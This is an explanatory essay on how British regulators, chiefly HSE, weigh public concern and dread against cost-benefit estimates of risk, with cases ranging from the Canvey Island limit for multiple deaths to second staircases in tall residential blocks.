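Strong enough public concern can justify spending that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. HSE follows official principles of good regulation, which require action in proportion to the risk, and it often estimates costs and benefits before proposing a rule. But it does not decide on the estimate alone. It accepts that the final cost of preventing each death may differ greatly from the £1 million VPF, and it sets no upper limit on the difference.

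Most of these limits depend on judgement, but the one on what duty-holders must do is firmer, because an employer can cite it when an inspector asks for more.

### The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more

HSE's only numerical criterion for societal concern, the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site, comes from Canvey Island. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work, the study there began with a dispute over a proposal to withdraw planning permission for an additional refinery. Two public inquiries followed. Nussey (1992) records that HSE gave them estimates of both individual and societal risk, prepared by the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. This was a change from HSE's usual practice in the 1970s and early 1980s, when its advice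 on major hazards relied mainly on professional judgement and sometimes on estimates of how likely a release was.

HSE treated the ministers' judgement that the risk was just tolerable as evidence of what society would tolerate, and turned it into a general limit. The Commission's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. The limit therefore rests on a political decision about one place, rather than on asking the public how much risk it would accept. Ministers were also dealing with existing installations, which would have been expensive to close or move.

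The criterion is stricter than HSE's limits for individual risk when many people live nearby. In the earlier example, an accident would kill 50 of a plant's 10,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's yearly risk of being killed by it was only 1 in a million, but the plant was at the limit for multiple deaths.

This result depends heavily on the number of neighbours. With 1,000 neighbours, the same accident would give each a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and with 100,000 the risk would be 1 in 10 million. The individual risk would reach HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, only if the plant had as few as 100 neighbours. With more than that, the plant would reach the limit for multiple deaths first.

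A cost-benefit analysis that counted only deaths would not reveal the problem either. The accident causes 0.01 deaths a year on average, or 0.2 over 20 years. At £1 million per death prevented, removing the danger for 20 years would be worth about £200,000 before any adjustment for time, the same as in the earlier example of a machine that endangers 200 workers. The only extra reason to act on the plant is the judgement that 50 deaths at once are worse for society than 50 deaths spread over many separate accidents.

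HSE says that its criterion applies particularly where there is some choice about accepting a hazard, such as whether a chemical works should keep operating beside a housing estate. It treats a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods, as a single industrial activity for this purpose. HSE gives a figure only for 50 deaths and refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending it to other numbers. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 500 or more would be intolerable if its frequency exceeded 1 in 50,000 a year. A regulator more averse to disasters would set a lower limit, and the single Canvey figure is not enough to determine which limit is right.

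HSE uses a different method when someone proposes new homes near an existing chemical plant. Refusing permission for unbuilt homes costs relatively little, so HSE can be more cautious. For most housing developments, it advises against permission if a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds if it would be below 1 in a million. Between those figures, HSE also considers the size of the site, how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. HSE therefore takes the number of people into account without setting a separate limit for multiple deaths.

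Work to extend the treatment of societal risk was slow. UKOPA's *Societal risk seminar* (2009), a notice from the pipeline operators' association, reports that HSE made initial estimates for all COMAH sites between 2001 and 2004. About 55 sites seemed likely to need revised policies on nearby development and on-site safety measures. HSE published proposals on the government's behalf in July 2007, and ministers agreed that work on implementation should go ahead. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for the technical advisers on that work, described methodological issues they still had to resolve before COMAH and planning decisions could explicitly account for societal risk.

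HSE's advice to operators, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now uses the 2001 limits for individual risk and adds an equivalent diagram for societal risk. Burnup and Smith, of the consultancy RAS, note that industry widely uses the 2001 framework to set its risk boundaries. They say HSE clearly defines the limits for individual risk but gives only guidance for societal risk.

### Mansfield's method for gauging concern

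The 50-deaths criterion could not measure concern about genetically modified micro-organisms, because HSE attributes that concern mainly to uncertainty and irreversible harm. The framework has no general measure of concern, because there are no agreed weights for comparing such different outcomes. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* offers departments a structured process for evaluating public concerns and finding possible policies.

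HSE's Risk Policy Unit commissioned Mansfield's model to find out whether concern could be measured or predicted. Mansfield first considered adapting the curves that analysts use for multiple deaths, but found they could not represent the more subjective sources of concern. He also considered counting newspaper column inches, which would have been an objective measure, but a hazard that had only just emerged would have no press coverage, and he could not find suitable data for many of the other factors. He therefore based the model on the judgement of a group.

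The group discusses the model's 26 features in turn, with written descriptions of what would deserve a score of 1, 4 or 7. A higher score always means more concern. The features include:

- whether people have a reasonable choice about exposure and can easily get information;
- whether the people at risk are vulnerable or receive none of the benefit;
- whether the harm evokes dread, appears only after a delay or is impossible to treat;
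- whether experts disagree or have given poor advice in the past;
- whether the responsible organisation has a poor record, weak regulation or little interest in controlling the risk;
- whether the public has an effective way to press for improvement.

Some features have separate scores for people and for the environment. If nobody else manages the risk, as in cycling or home repairs, the group can switch off the part of the model that deals with distrust of managers.

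A spreadsheet then combines the scores through a branching diagram, like the fault trees engineers use to work out how a machine might fail. At some branches one high score is enough to produce a high result, while at others all the scores must be high. The scores are not probabilities, so the usual mathematics of fault trees does not apply. Mansfield tried several ways of combining them and chose the one that best produced the results he wanted at each branch.

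The model produces an overall score from 1 to 7 and separate scores for six factors: lack of choice, the size of the perceived risk, dread, unfairness, distrust of the available knowledge, and distrust of the managers. Mansfield suggests that a chart of the six scores side by side can help a regulator choose a response, such as better information, independent checks, further research or tighter enforcement. Only some of these responses require new law, so a high score alone does not mean that HSE should choose a stricter legal instrument.

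In the main trial, three groups of HSE staff scored 11 hazards, including asbestos, workplace stress, hospital infections, adventure activities and the contained use of genetically modified organisms. They then compared the results with an intuitive ranking they had made at the start. Participants thought the model covered the relevant issues. After the project ended in May 2002, Mansfield's team used the model in further workshops, including one with the Commission, on subjects such as mobile phones and genetically modified food.

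The trial is weak evidence that the model measures what the public thinks. HSE's staff knew a great deal about these hazards and might be more or less worried than other people. The match between the scores and the participants' own rankings shows that the model reflects their intuition, but their intuition could be wrong. Mansfield also compared the model with an earlier survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues. That is a more independent check, but he built the model partly on ideas from that survey, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

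Another difficulty is that some features affect the model's overall score in more than one way. Distrust of expert advice, for example, makes the model treat people as less able to choose for themselves, and it also adds to concern directly. This may be realistic, but it gives distrust extra influence that a reader could easily miss. Users can change the weight of each feature, but Mansfield had little data to show what the weights should be. He advised users not to rely on small differences between overall scores, and suggested sorting issues into low, moderate and high concern by comparing them with familiar hazards.

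The choice of group can also change the answer. Mansfield recommended groups drawn from society at large or from a particular interest group, and he warned against choosing people with a fixed view or describing the hazard in a leading way. He thought the public would need clearer instructions, or someone familiar with the model to guide them. If a group could not agree on a score, it could run the model with each value to see whether the disagreement mattered. This helps with disagreement within one group, but HSE would still have to decide what to do if residents near a laboratory and the scientists who worked there gave very different results.

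Mansfield did not claim that a high score should determine a decision. He asked whether it is better to reduce a large, familiar risk that worries few people, such as road accidents, or a tiny risk that worries many. Where experts understand a risk well, he thought a regulator might do better to act on the technical evidence and explain its reasons. He advised more caution where people distrust the estimates or think the risk is unfairly shared. He listed how much concern should guide decisions, compared with technical estimates of risk, as a subject for further research.

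## British cases in which concern outweighed low measured risk

In the five cases below, British governments and regulators acted on public concern although the average risk was low or HSE gave no estimate of it. A low average can hide a small group in much greater danger, or the risk of a disaster too rare to show up in recent figures. A case therefore gives stronger support for regulating on the ground of concern if people objected to the low risk itself than if they had noticed a danger that the average concealed.

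### Adventure activity centres

In March 1993 four teenagers from a Plymouth school died while canoeing at sea in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. David Jamieson, their local MP, introduced a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. According to *Safety proposals 'too lax'* in the education newspaper Tes, the government adopted the bill in January 1995. It became the Activity Centres (Young Persons' Safety) Act 1995.

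At ministers' request, the Health and Safety Commission consulted on regulations to license commercial providers. According to HSE, the consultation paper acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low and that the authorities normally reserved licensing for work that could endanger large numbers of people if badly managed, such as making explosives, running nuclear plants or handling asbestos. Respondents still supported licensing, and the regulations came into force in April 1996.

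HSE treats this response as a sign of societal concern, but respondents had little chance to choose anything milder. Tes reported that, according to the Commission, Parliament had already decided to use licensing. The Commission's main decision was which activities were hazardous enough to include, and it chose caving, climbing, trekking and watersports. Parliament's decision gave the democratic endorsement that HSE looks for, but the consultation came too late to test whether the public would have been content with guidance or a code of practice.

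The concern was mostly about whether particular centres were badly run, which a low national death rate cannot show. The official document that Tes quoted blamed the deaths on a failure of management. Parents cannot easily find out for themselves how well a centre is run. Licensing addresses that worry directly, because an inspector examines each provider. HSE describes the concern a little differently, as an expectation of very high standards from organisations that set young people challenges they would not otherwise meet.

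The scope of the scheme also suggests that Parliament was responding to more than the level of danger. A provider needs a licence only if it sells the activities to people under 18. According to HSE, the scheme does not cover schools teaching their own pupils, voluntary groups taking out their own members, or children accompanied by their parents. A child may run the same risk climbing a cliff with a youth club as with a paid provider, but only the paid provider needs a licence.

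#### Two attempts to abolish licensing

In 2010 Lord Young, a former cabinet minister, reviewed health and safety law for the government in *Common Sense, Common Safety*. He recommended abolishing the Adventure Activities Licensing Authority and replacing licensing with a code of practice. HSE said in *Recommendation to abolish the Adventure Activities Licensing Authority* (2011) that it was working towards this and expected licensing to last until late 2012. It warned that the legislation had to pass through significant stages, some involving the devolved administrations. According to a CPA notice about the review, the Scottish and Welsh governments both decided to keep a statutory scheme.

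HSE later consulted on what should replace licensing in England. It described the activities as low-risk and noted that nobody had been prosecuted under the current regulations, which date from 2004. That is weak evidence either way, since it could mean that licensing was unnecessary or that it was working. HSE also estimated that abolition would save the adventure sector in England £1.7 million over ten years. At the 2001 VPF of £1 million, licensing would be worth that much if it prevented two deaths in a decade, and officials have since raised the VPF. The scheme might therefore pass a cost-benefit analysis, even though HSE presents it as a case where societal factors dominated such analysis. But deaths were already rare, so it is hard to know whether licensing prevented any.

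The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) opposed abolition. It argued that children are owed greater care than the general public, that outdoor activities without proper regulation are dangerous, and that local authorities would have to bear the cost of checking centres. Its members earn their living from injury claims, so it was not neutral, but its last point is fair. If many schools and councils had to make their own checks, abolition might shift the cost of inspection to them rather than remove it.

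Licensing continued after 2012. HSE reviewed it again in 2018 and, according to a parliamentary answer published on the website Parallel Parliament, decided against extending it to voluntary organisations. Later that year, according to Spridgeon's *HSE approves the removal of the Adventure Activity Licensing Regulations* (2018), HSE's board approved replacing the regulations with a non-statutory scheme run by the industry.

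That did not happen either. In *Adventure activities licensing proposed changes* (2024), HSE asked only for views on how long licences should last and how it should assess applications. As a result, a provider with a good record can now gain an extra year at each renewal, up to a limit, according to the Institute for Outdoor Learning's *Changes to the Adventure Activities Licensing Authority from 1 April 2025*. HSE has been the licensing authority since 2007. It issues, refuses and revokes licences and passes applications to a separate body, Adventure RMS, for inspection, according to HSE's *Inspection of adventure activity providers*. HSE's *The adventure activities licensing scheme legislation*, updated in May 2026, shows the regulations still in force.

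The scheme has therefore outlasted two official decisions to end it. This supports the earlier point that rules adopted because of public concern are hard to withdraw, although the need to legislate and the position of the devolved governments may explain the delay just as well as any lasting concern.

### Domestic gas

In the late 1990s, a member of the public had a 1 in 1,510,000 chance each year of being killed by gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. In a population of about 57 million, that works out to about 38 deaths a year. The risk was in the broadly acceptable region, so its size alone gave HSE little reason to act.

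The public was still concerned, particularly about landlords who avoided paying for simple safety checks. HSE says that such concerns "override averaged numerical considerations". It responded with firm enforcement and publicity about the importance of annual gas appliance checks. These are among the least burdensome responses a regulator can make, and they cost landlords who already obeyed the law almost nothing.

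HSE averaged the risk over the whole population of Great Britain, including people with no gas supply and people whose boilers were regularly serviced, so its figure could hide much higher risks for some people. Suppose that half of the 38 deaths occurred among the 1% of people, about 570,000, with the most neglected appliances. Their yearly risk would be 1 in 30,000, about 50 times the average and well inside the tolerable region, where HSE expects further precautions. If the same 19 deaths occurred among only 190,000 people, their risk would be 1 in 10,000, HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE does not publish the real distribution.

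On this reading, HSE could have justified acting without the idea of societal concern. Its own method of assessing risk to a hypothetical person would have been enough if that person was a tenant whose landlord never had the boiler checked. Public concern was still useful because it drew attention to a group whose higher risk the average had hidden. A better risk estimate would also not have removed the unfairness of the landlord saving money while the tenant bore the risk.

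### Young people and lead

The ban on employing people under 18 in certain lead work is different, because HSE does not claim that the risk was low. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 banned young people and women of reproductive capacity from specific jobs in lead smelting and refining and in making lead-acid batteries, where workers could be exposed to high levels of lead. Other adults could still do these jobs under the usual controls.

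HSE gives different reasons for the two parts of the ban. Both began as restrictions based mainly on ethical considerations. For women there was now a scientific reason, because researchers had found that lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult. For young people, HSE cites the consultation on the draft regulations, which confirmed "continuing societal concerns" about employing them in such work. HSE does not estimate how much more harm lead would do to a 17-year-old worker than to an 18-year-old.

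HSE's accepted grounds for a ban include doubt about whether a risk should be run at all and doubt about the controls. The first fits this case better, because doubt about the controls would have applied to adults too. People seem to have objected to a firm exposing someone so young to a serious poison, however carefully, which is a moral judgement about who may run a risk. The low measured risk was not an average that concealed a higher risk to some people.

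Concern therefore did decide this case, but the case gives little guidance on harder ones. Firms could presumably hire adults instead, so the ban probably cost them little. It also continued an existing restriction, and nobody had to close a plant. A ban on an activity with large benefits and no easy substitute would need a stronger argument than this ban did. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002, which replaced the 1998 set, kept the prohibition.

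### Train protection

In September 1997 a passenger train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a goods train, killing seven people. In October 1999 another train passed a red signal a few miles away at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express, killing 31. The risk of rail travel was very low, about 1 death in 43 million passenger journeys, but the crashes led to a long public argument about equipment that could have stopped the trains automatically.

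In August 1999, before the second crash, the government made the Railway Safety Regulations 1999, which required train operators and the track owner to fit a train protection system by the start of 2004. The industry chose the Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Ladbroke Grove added to the pressure for better protection but did not prompt the original rule.

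The VPF gives a rough idea of how much spending an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have supported. The two crashes killed 38 people, so at £1 million per death prevented, equipment that stopped both would have been worth about £38 million, plus the value of preventing the injuries and damage. If two such crashes happened every ten years, 20 years of protection would be worth about £76 million before any adjustment for time. Any further spending would have to be justified by the legal bias towards safety or by societal concern. The 2001 framework does not estimate what train protection cost per death prevented, so it does not show how far the railways' spending exceeded the VPF.

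The average did not show the higher risk to regular passengers. Someone who made two journeys every day ran about 17 times the yearly risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, though still much less than the average risk of dying in a road accident. The average also combined years when almost no passengers died in crashes with years when dozens did. Drivers passing red signals were a known cause of disasters and could cause another at any time.

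Neither point fully explains the reaction, because regular drivers also run more than the average risk and the causes of road crashes are well known too. Researchers have tried to measure directly whether people value preventing a rail death more highly than preventing a road death.

### Second staircases in tall residential buildings

The most recent case comes from housing, where a different department made the decision and did not apply HSE's framework. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London with a single staircase, killed 72 people. The government has since banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks in England and required sprinklers in new blocks above 11 metres. In March 2024 it changed its fire safety guidance, Approved Document B, to call for a second staircase in new residential buildings with a storey 18 metres or more above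 the ground.

A second staircase gives residents another way out if smoke fills the first, and gives firefighters a separate way in. It also helps if the fire service has to abandon its usual "stay put" advice, under which residents remain in their flats while crews deal with a fire elsewhere in the building. The minister gave similar reasons in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

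#### The measured risk

The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Impact Assessment on the introduction of Second Staircases in residential buildings* (2024) estimated from fire statistics that about two residential buildings of the height covered, or 1 in 6,750, have a fire that affects the whole building each year. Officials lowered this to 1 in 50,000 a year for new blocks because of sprinklers, safer walls and closer supervision of construction. They used the lower figure as the chance of a "major incident", in which smoke spreads into the staircase and traps people. They assumed a 1 in 1,000,000 chance a year of a catastrophe, in which fire or structural damage spreads rapidly and makes the staircase unusable.

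The department acknowledged that these are informed guesses. It had no closely comparable incidents to count. Of more than 35,000 fires in buildings of four or more storeys between 2010 and 2022, only one led to the evacuation of more than 250 people, and about 95% required no evacuation. The department classed most of the data used to estimate the benefits as low quality.

It then valued each death prevented at £2.5 million, each major injury at £275,000 and each minor injury at £21,000. The comparison covers buildings constructed over ten years and their use over the following 60 years.

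| Height of building | Cost | Benefit in deaths and injuries prevented | Benefit for each £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 metres | £1,187 million | £0.8 million | 0.07p |
| 30 to 50 metres | £627 million | £0.7 million | 0.10p |
| Above 50 metres | £865 million | £7.7 million | 0.89p |
| All | £2,679 million | £9.1 million | 0.34p |

The total benefit is equivalent to preventing fewer than four deaths. The cost is therefore about £740 million for each death prevented, or its equivalent in injuries, which is nearly 300 times the official value of preventing a death (own calculation). Even under the department's most favourable assumptions, the cost is 29 times the benefit. Based on these figures alone, a legal test of gross disproportion could hardly require the staircase.

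The benefit is concentrated in the tallest buildings because they take longest to evacuate. Consultants modelled evacuations for the department and found that, in a major incident in a block 140 metres high, a second staircase would save about 1,080 people from being trapped. In blocks below 50 metres it would save fewer than one person on average, because almost everyone could leave in time by a single staircase.

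#### Why the government went ahead

The department wrote that the rationale could not rest only on comparing costs with the benefits it could price. It pointed out that a disaster like Grenfell also harms the mental health of many people who were not in the building, disrupts the insurance and housing markets, and leads to expensive repairs to other buildings. It put no figure on these effects or on the greater sense of safety residents might feel. This reasoning resembles HSE's account of societal concern because it is about the wider reaction to a rare disaster, although the department did not mention loss of trust in government.

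The department also cited public support, based on a consultation. Professional bodies were prominent among the supporters. RIBA Journal, the magazine of the Royal Institute of British Architects, described the final rule as a huge win for a coalition of building and fire safety groups led by the institute. The coalition's members have expert knowledge, so their support counts for more than general unease, but it is not evidence of what residents or taxpayers in general thought.

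Concern had the clearest effect on the height threshold. The government first proposed requiring second staircases only above 30 metres, at a cost of about £1.5 billion. After the consultation it lowered the threshold to 18 metres, which added nearly £1.2 billion to the cost and £0.8 million to the benefits. The department also cited consistency, since 18 metres matches the legal definition of a higher-risk building and the standard in Scotland. But ministers rejected two versions of the policy with evacuation lifts, which would have cost £4.0 billion and £5.7 billion, partly because of the effect on house-building.

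Even under the cheaper version, the department expected some sites to become unprofitable, some developments to include fewer affordable homes, and some flats to be smaller. That version covered about 49,000 planned homes a year, nearly a quarter of recent new building in England, and about 12,000 of them were affordable homes. People who lose the chance of a home as a result are less visible than the residents of a burning tower. Economists also make a broader objection to the whole approach, which is that spending of this kind leads to deaths elsewhere.

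The change was made through guidance, so a developer may still show that a different design meets the law, but the department expects the industry to treat a second staircase as the norm. It allowed 30 months for the change, and *Second staircases in residential buildings*, a note by the lawyer Mirza, gives the starting date as 30 September 2026. Evacuation lifts are now being considered again. In its *Review of Approved Document B*, HSE consulted on requiring them in new tall blocks and estimated that this would cost business about £4.8 million a year if the threshold were 11 metres, compared with the department's figure of £282 million a year for second staircases.

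#### Low risk or hidden danger?

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to action against a risk that is itself low. The average risk hides some variation, because the danger is greatest in very tall blocks, but the largest share of the cost falls on the shortest buildings, where each pound buys the least benefit. Private developers bear most of that cost. The rule applies only to new blocks, which already have to meet stricter standards, so it does not protect people in existing blocks, who may be in more danger.

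A defender of the rule could explain it by possible error in the risk estimates, and such doubt is reasonable because official standards had also seemed adequate before Grenfell. But the error would have to be very large to justify the staircase by itself. The department calculated that the benefits would match the costs only if both kinds of incident were about 300 times more likely than it had assumed. For the major incident, that means a yearly chance of about 1 in 170 for each building, some 40 times the present rate of whole-building fires in blocks of this height.

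The department also calculated that the policy would break even if residents were willing to pay an average of £136 each per year, for 70 years, for the peace of mind of having a second staircase in their building. It did not estimate whether they would pay that much.

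## Dread: attempts to measure and price it

The housing department left open how much residents would pay for the reassurance of a second staircase. Researchers have tried to measure feelings of this kind since the 1970s, first by asking people to rate different dangers and later by asking how much of one risk they would accept to avoid another. They have mostly studied dread, the fear that some causes of death provoke beyond what their likelihood would explain.

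### What makes a hazard seem risky

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Three groups were lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a service club) and the fourth was made up of experts. Each person put the items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky as the lowest item.

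The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. *Rating the Risks* reported that the experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Lay people's scores followed the estimates only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts ranked it much lower and ranked surgery and X-rays higher than the lay groups did.

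One reason was that lay people were thinking about disasters. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in an especially bad year, almost 40% of respondents said more than 10,000, and more than a quarter said 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of American reactors, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths, with odds of about 1 in 2 million a year.

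Participants also rated every item on nine characteristics, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, can control it, understand it and dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all the undesirable ones. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, together with their estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' risk scores.

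Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to think that they understood and could control the risks they ran voluntarily. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related ratings, and found two. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic called them "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread risk combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair sharing of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines harm that is unobservable or delayed with hazards that are new to science. Dread risk mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation.

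This is good evidence that lay people want stricter control of some hazards than death rates alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence that fear is the reason, because the "dread risk" factor includes unfairness and lack of control as well as fear. The participants also gave up nothing by asking for strict regulation, so to measure how much people value avoiding dread, researchers had to ask them to make trade-offs.

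### The Newcastle experiment

HSE commissioned two experiments that did this and published them in 2007 in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, alongside Spackman's review. In one, a University of Newcastle team studied accidents and murders that kill people at once or within hours. Late in 2003 the team met 78 people in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London, usually in groups of four, and told them to think only about their own safety.

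Participants imagined that a cut in safety spending would increase one of two risks. They chose which risk should rise, then said how large that increase would have to be before they would prefer the increase in the other risk. At first they knew only the size of each risk, with the causes of death labelled by letter. They then discussed how bad each kind of death would be, ranked the causes from worst to best, and answered the same questions with the causes named. Every question included murder as one of the two risks, so that the researchers could compare the other causes with it.

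A simplified example, using figures from the researchers' illustration, shows how the method separates dread from the size of a risk. Suppose cause A kills 400 people in 50 million each year and cause B kills 10. A participant who does not know what the causes are must accept an extra risk of 10 in 50 million from one of them. She chooses B because it is rarer, and says she would accept an increase of up to 400 in B before preferring the increase of 10 in A. An increase of 400 in B is therefore as bad to her as an increase of 10 in A, so she gives each unit of risk from B one-fortieth the weight of a unit from A.

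She then learns that A is being hit by a car while walking and B is a train crash. Now she will let B rise by only 200, so each unit of B counts one-twentieth as much as a unit of A. The sizes of the risks have not changed, so the researchers would attribute the doubling of B's weight to dread.

Most participants reasoned as she did in her first answer, when she chose to add almost 400 to her total risk of death rather than 10. When the questions did not name the causes, 53 people tried to make the two risks more equal. Another 13 put the increase on the larger risk because it would be a smaller proportion of the total. Only 5 kept the total increase as small as possible. Most people kept the same strategy once they knew the causes, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers.

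The table gives the dread scores from the averaging method that the researchers trusted most, with pedestrian accidents set at 1. The last two columns show how much people valued preventing each kind of death compared with a road death. They come from earlier research for HSE and other departments, done before and after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

| Cause of death | Yearly deaths per 50 million people | Dread score | Value against a road death, before the crash | Value against a road death, after the crash |
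|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train accident | 40 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 2.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Car driver or passenger | 1,400 | 1.06 and 1.58 (two groups) | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous production plant | 250 | 1.56 | – | – |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.54 | – | – |
| Domestic fire | 400 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Accident in the home | 2,000 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 | – | – |

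Murder, with 250 deaths in 50 million, was the most dreaded by this method. The researchers concluded that people clearly dread murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. They found mixed evidence for production plants, domestic fires, car accidents and accidents in the home, and little or no dread of pedestrian accidents.

The order of these causes is more reliable than the scores. In the researchers' example, six imaginary people all double the weight they give to cause B, yet the dread effect is 2 or 1.36 depending on how their answers are averaged. The real answers varied much more. Under one method, car accidents scored 2,036 with all participants included and 1.03 when the researchers left one person out. The score for train accidents ranged from 0.52 to 18.77, depending on the method. The researchers preferred the method least distorted by a few extreme answers,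 and its results broadly agreed with the participants' own rankings.

The researchers also interviewed 13 participants afterwards. Four had abandoned their usual strategy on at least one question because they feared one kind of death so much. "The fire terrifies me," one of them said. The moderators had asked everyone to think only of themselves, but one participant, who worked with victims of crime, wanted people protected from murder before fire because a murderer intends the harm. Another thought of the families left behind. The dread scores therefore include some moral judgement and some concern for other people.

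### Why the researchers advised a single value

People dread train accidents more than car accidents, but they don't value preventing rail deaths more highly. Before the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, they valued preventing a rail death at 17% less than preventing a road death, and afterwards they valued the two equally. The researchers think this is because people care less about reducing a risk that is already tiny. A person is 35 times more likely to die in a car than in a train, which in their view offsets the greater dread of trains.

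To test this, the team fitted an equation in which the value of preventing a death depends on its dread score and its usual frequency. Dread accounted for 98% of the predicted value of preventing a rail death, but less than half for a road death. The equation fitted well, but the researchers conceded that this was largely because they had only five data points, two of which were for roads. It also predicted a value of £0.73 million for preventing a death in a domestic fire, when the earlier research implied about £1.11 million. The direct comparisons in the table are better evidence that dread did not raise the value of preventing a death.

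The researchers advised HSE to use the roads VPF, then £1.38 million at 2004 prices, for all the causes they had studied. They added that a single figure would be convenient to administer and would treat people in different situations equally.

This advice depends on whether the effect of frequency deserves any weight. The researchers calculated in an appendix that, for someone who simply wants to stay alive, cutting a risk by 10 in 50 million is worth almost exactly the same whether it starts at 40 or 1,400 in 50 million. Trying to level the two risks would be rational only if they were out of a few hundred instead of 50 million, and the researchers suggested that participants may have ignored the 50 million. If so, the single value lets a mistake about numbers cancel a real preference about ways of dying, and a regulator that cares about preferences should spend more to prevent dreaded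 deaths. If people do care about keeping their different risks at similar levels, the single value is right. The experiment could not show which is true.

The rail figures also suggest that dread can change quickly. After the Ladbroke Grove crash, the relative value of preventing a rail death rose by a fifth, which the researchers attributed to media coverage and the political reaction. They thought regulators might reduce dread by publicising safety improvements, and proposed testing whether giving different groups negative, neutral or positive information about a risk changed their valuations. A valuation taken just after a crash may be a poor guide to how much to spend on a railway safety system, which may last for decades.

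### The citizens' experiment

In the other experiment, researchers from the University of East Anglia, Durham University and Queen Mary, University of London, asked 313 people to judge, as citizens, what society should prevent, instead of thinking about their own safety. They questioned people in groups in Cambridge, Darlington, Durham, Norwich and Stockton.

Each question described two sets of deaths and asked which was worse. The researchers had meant to ask which deaths the government should give priority to preventing, but in trials too many people ticked the less unpleasant outcome by mistake. The descriptions varied in the number of deaths, the victims' ages, the length and severity of their suffering, and who was most to blame. As in Newcastle, participants answered first without knowing the causes of death and later with the causes named.

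When only one feature differed, most people agreed:

- 85% thought deaths of people aged 17 to 40 worse than deaths of people over 60;
- 83% thought deaths after three to five years of suffering worse than deaths after a few minutes;
- 74% thought deaths that were the fault of business or government worse than deaths that were the victims' own fault.

The researchers used the rest of the answers to estimate how much each feature changed the badness of a death. The quick death of someone over 60, with nobody to blame, scored 1. A victim aged 17 to 40 added 0.293, severe suffering added 0.196, and blame on business or government added 0.345. If the victim was to blame, the score fell by 0.231. A car driver aged 17 to 40 who caused the crash therefore scored 1 + 0.293 − 0.231 = 1.062. A rail passenger of the same age who suffered severely and died through the fault of business or government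 scored 1.834.

By these scores, the rail death is 1.73 times as bad as the car death. The ratio falls to 1.42 if nobody was to blame for the car crash, and to 1.16 if another person caused it. The apparent premium for rail safety therefore came mostly from a judgement about blame. The remaining 16% comes from the assumptions that the rail passenger suffers more and that a business or the government is at fault, so it also has little to do with fear of trains.

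Participants' reactions to named causes support this reading. When asked to compare the deaths of 10 rail passengers with those of 25 car drivers who were at fault, 73% thought the rail deaths worse. Only 41% did when the 25 were car passengers killed in a crash someone else had caused.

The researchers multiplied the road VPF of £1.25 million by the ratio of 1.73 to get £2.16 million for a rail death, but their own model makes this step doubtful. The model fitted the answers only if extra deaths counted for much less than the first few, so that 50 deaths were about 1.6 times as bad as 10, rather than five times. On that scale, a ratio of 1.73 means participants would see 10 rail deaths as equal to about 62 deaths of drivers at fault, and a ratio of 1.16 means about 16 deaths of car passengers (own calculation). Taken literally, the answers imply a much higher value for rail safety than £2.16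 million. More likely, people answering a questionnaire do not multiply by the number of victims, in which case the answers show what people care about but not how much a regulator should pay for it.

Naming a cause also changed the answers in ways the four features did not predict. When the causes were unnamed, 48% of participants thought 25 deaths that were the fault of business or government were worse than 50 deaths that were the victims' own fault. When participants learned the causes were asbestos and smoking, the share rose to 75%. Deaths from carbon monoxide poisoning also seemed worse once people knew the cause, and several participants wrote that failing to check gas appliances was neglect. HSE had heard the same complaint about landlords.

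The two experiments also gave different results for pedestrians. The Newcastle participants dreaded dying as a pedestrian least of all, but in the citizens' model a pedestrian's death counted as 22% worse than that of a driver at fault, even though the pedestrian was over 60 and the driver was under 40. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to serve people as users of a service who want to be safe, or as citizens with views about who deserves protection.

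### The cancer premium

HSE's rules for cost-benefit analysis give preventing a death the same value however people die, except that they double it for cancer. A ventilation system that prevented 0.2 of a cancer death over its life would be worth about £400,000 at 2001 prices, twice as much as the safety device in the earlier dangerous machine example. HSE based the doubling on a preliminary assessment of what people would pay to reduce the risk of cancer.

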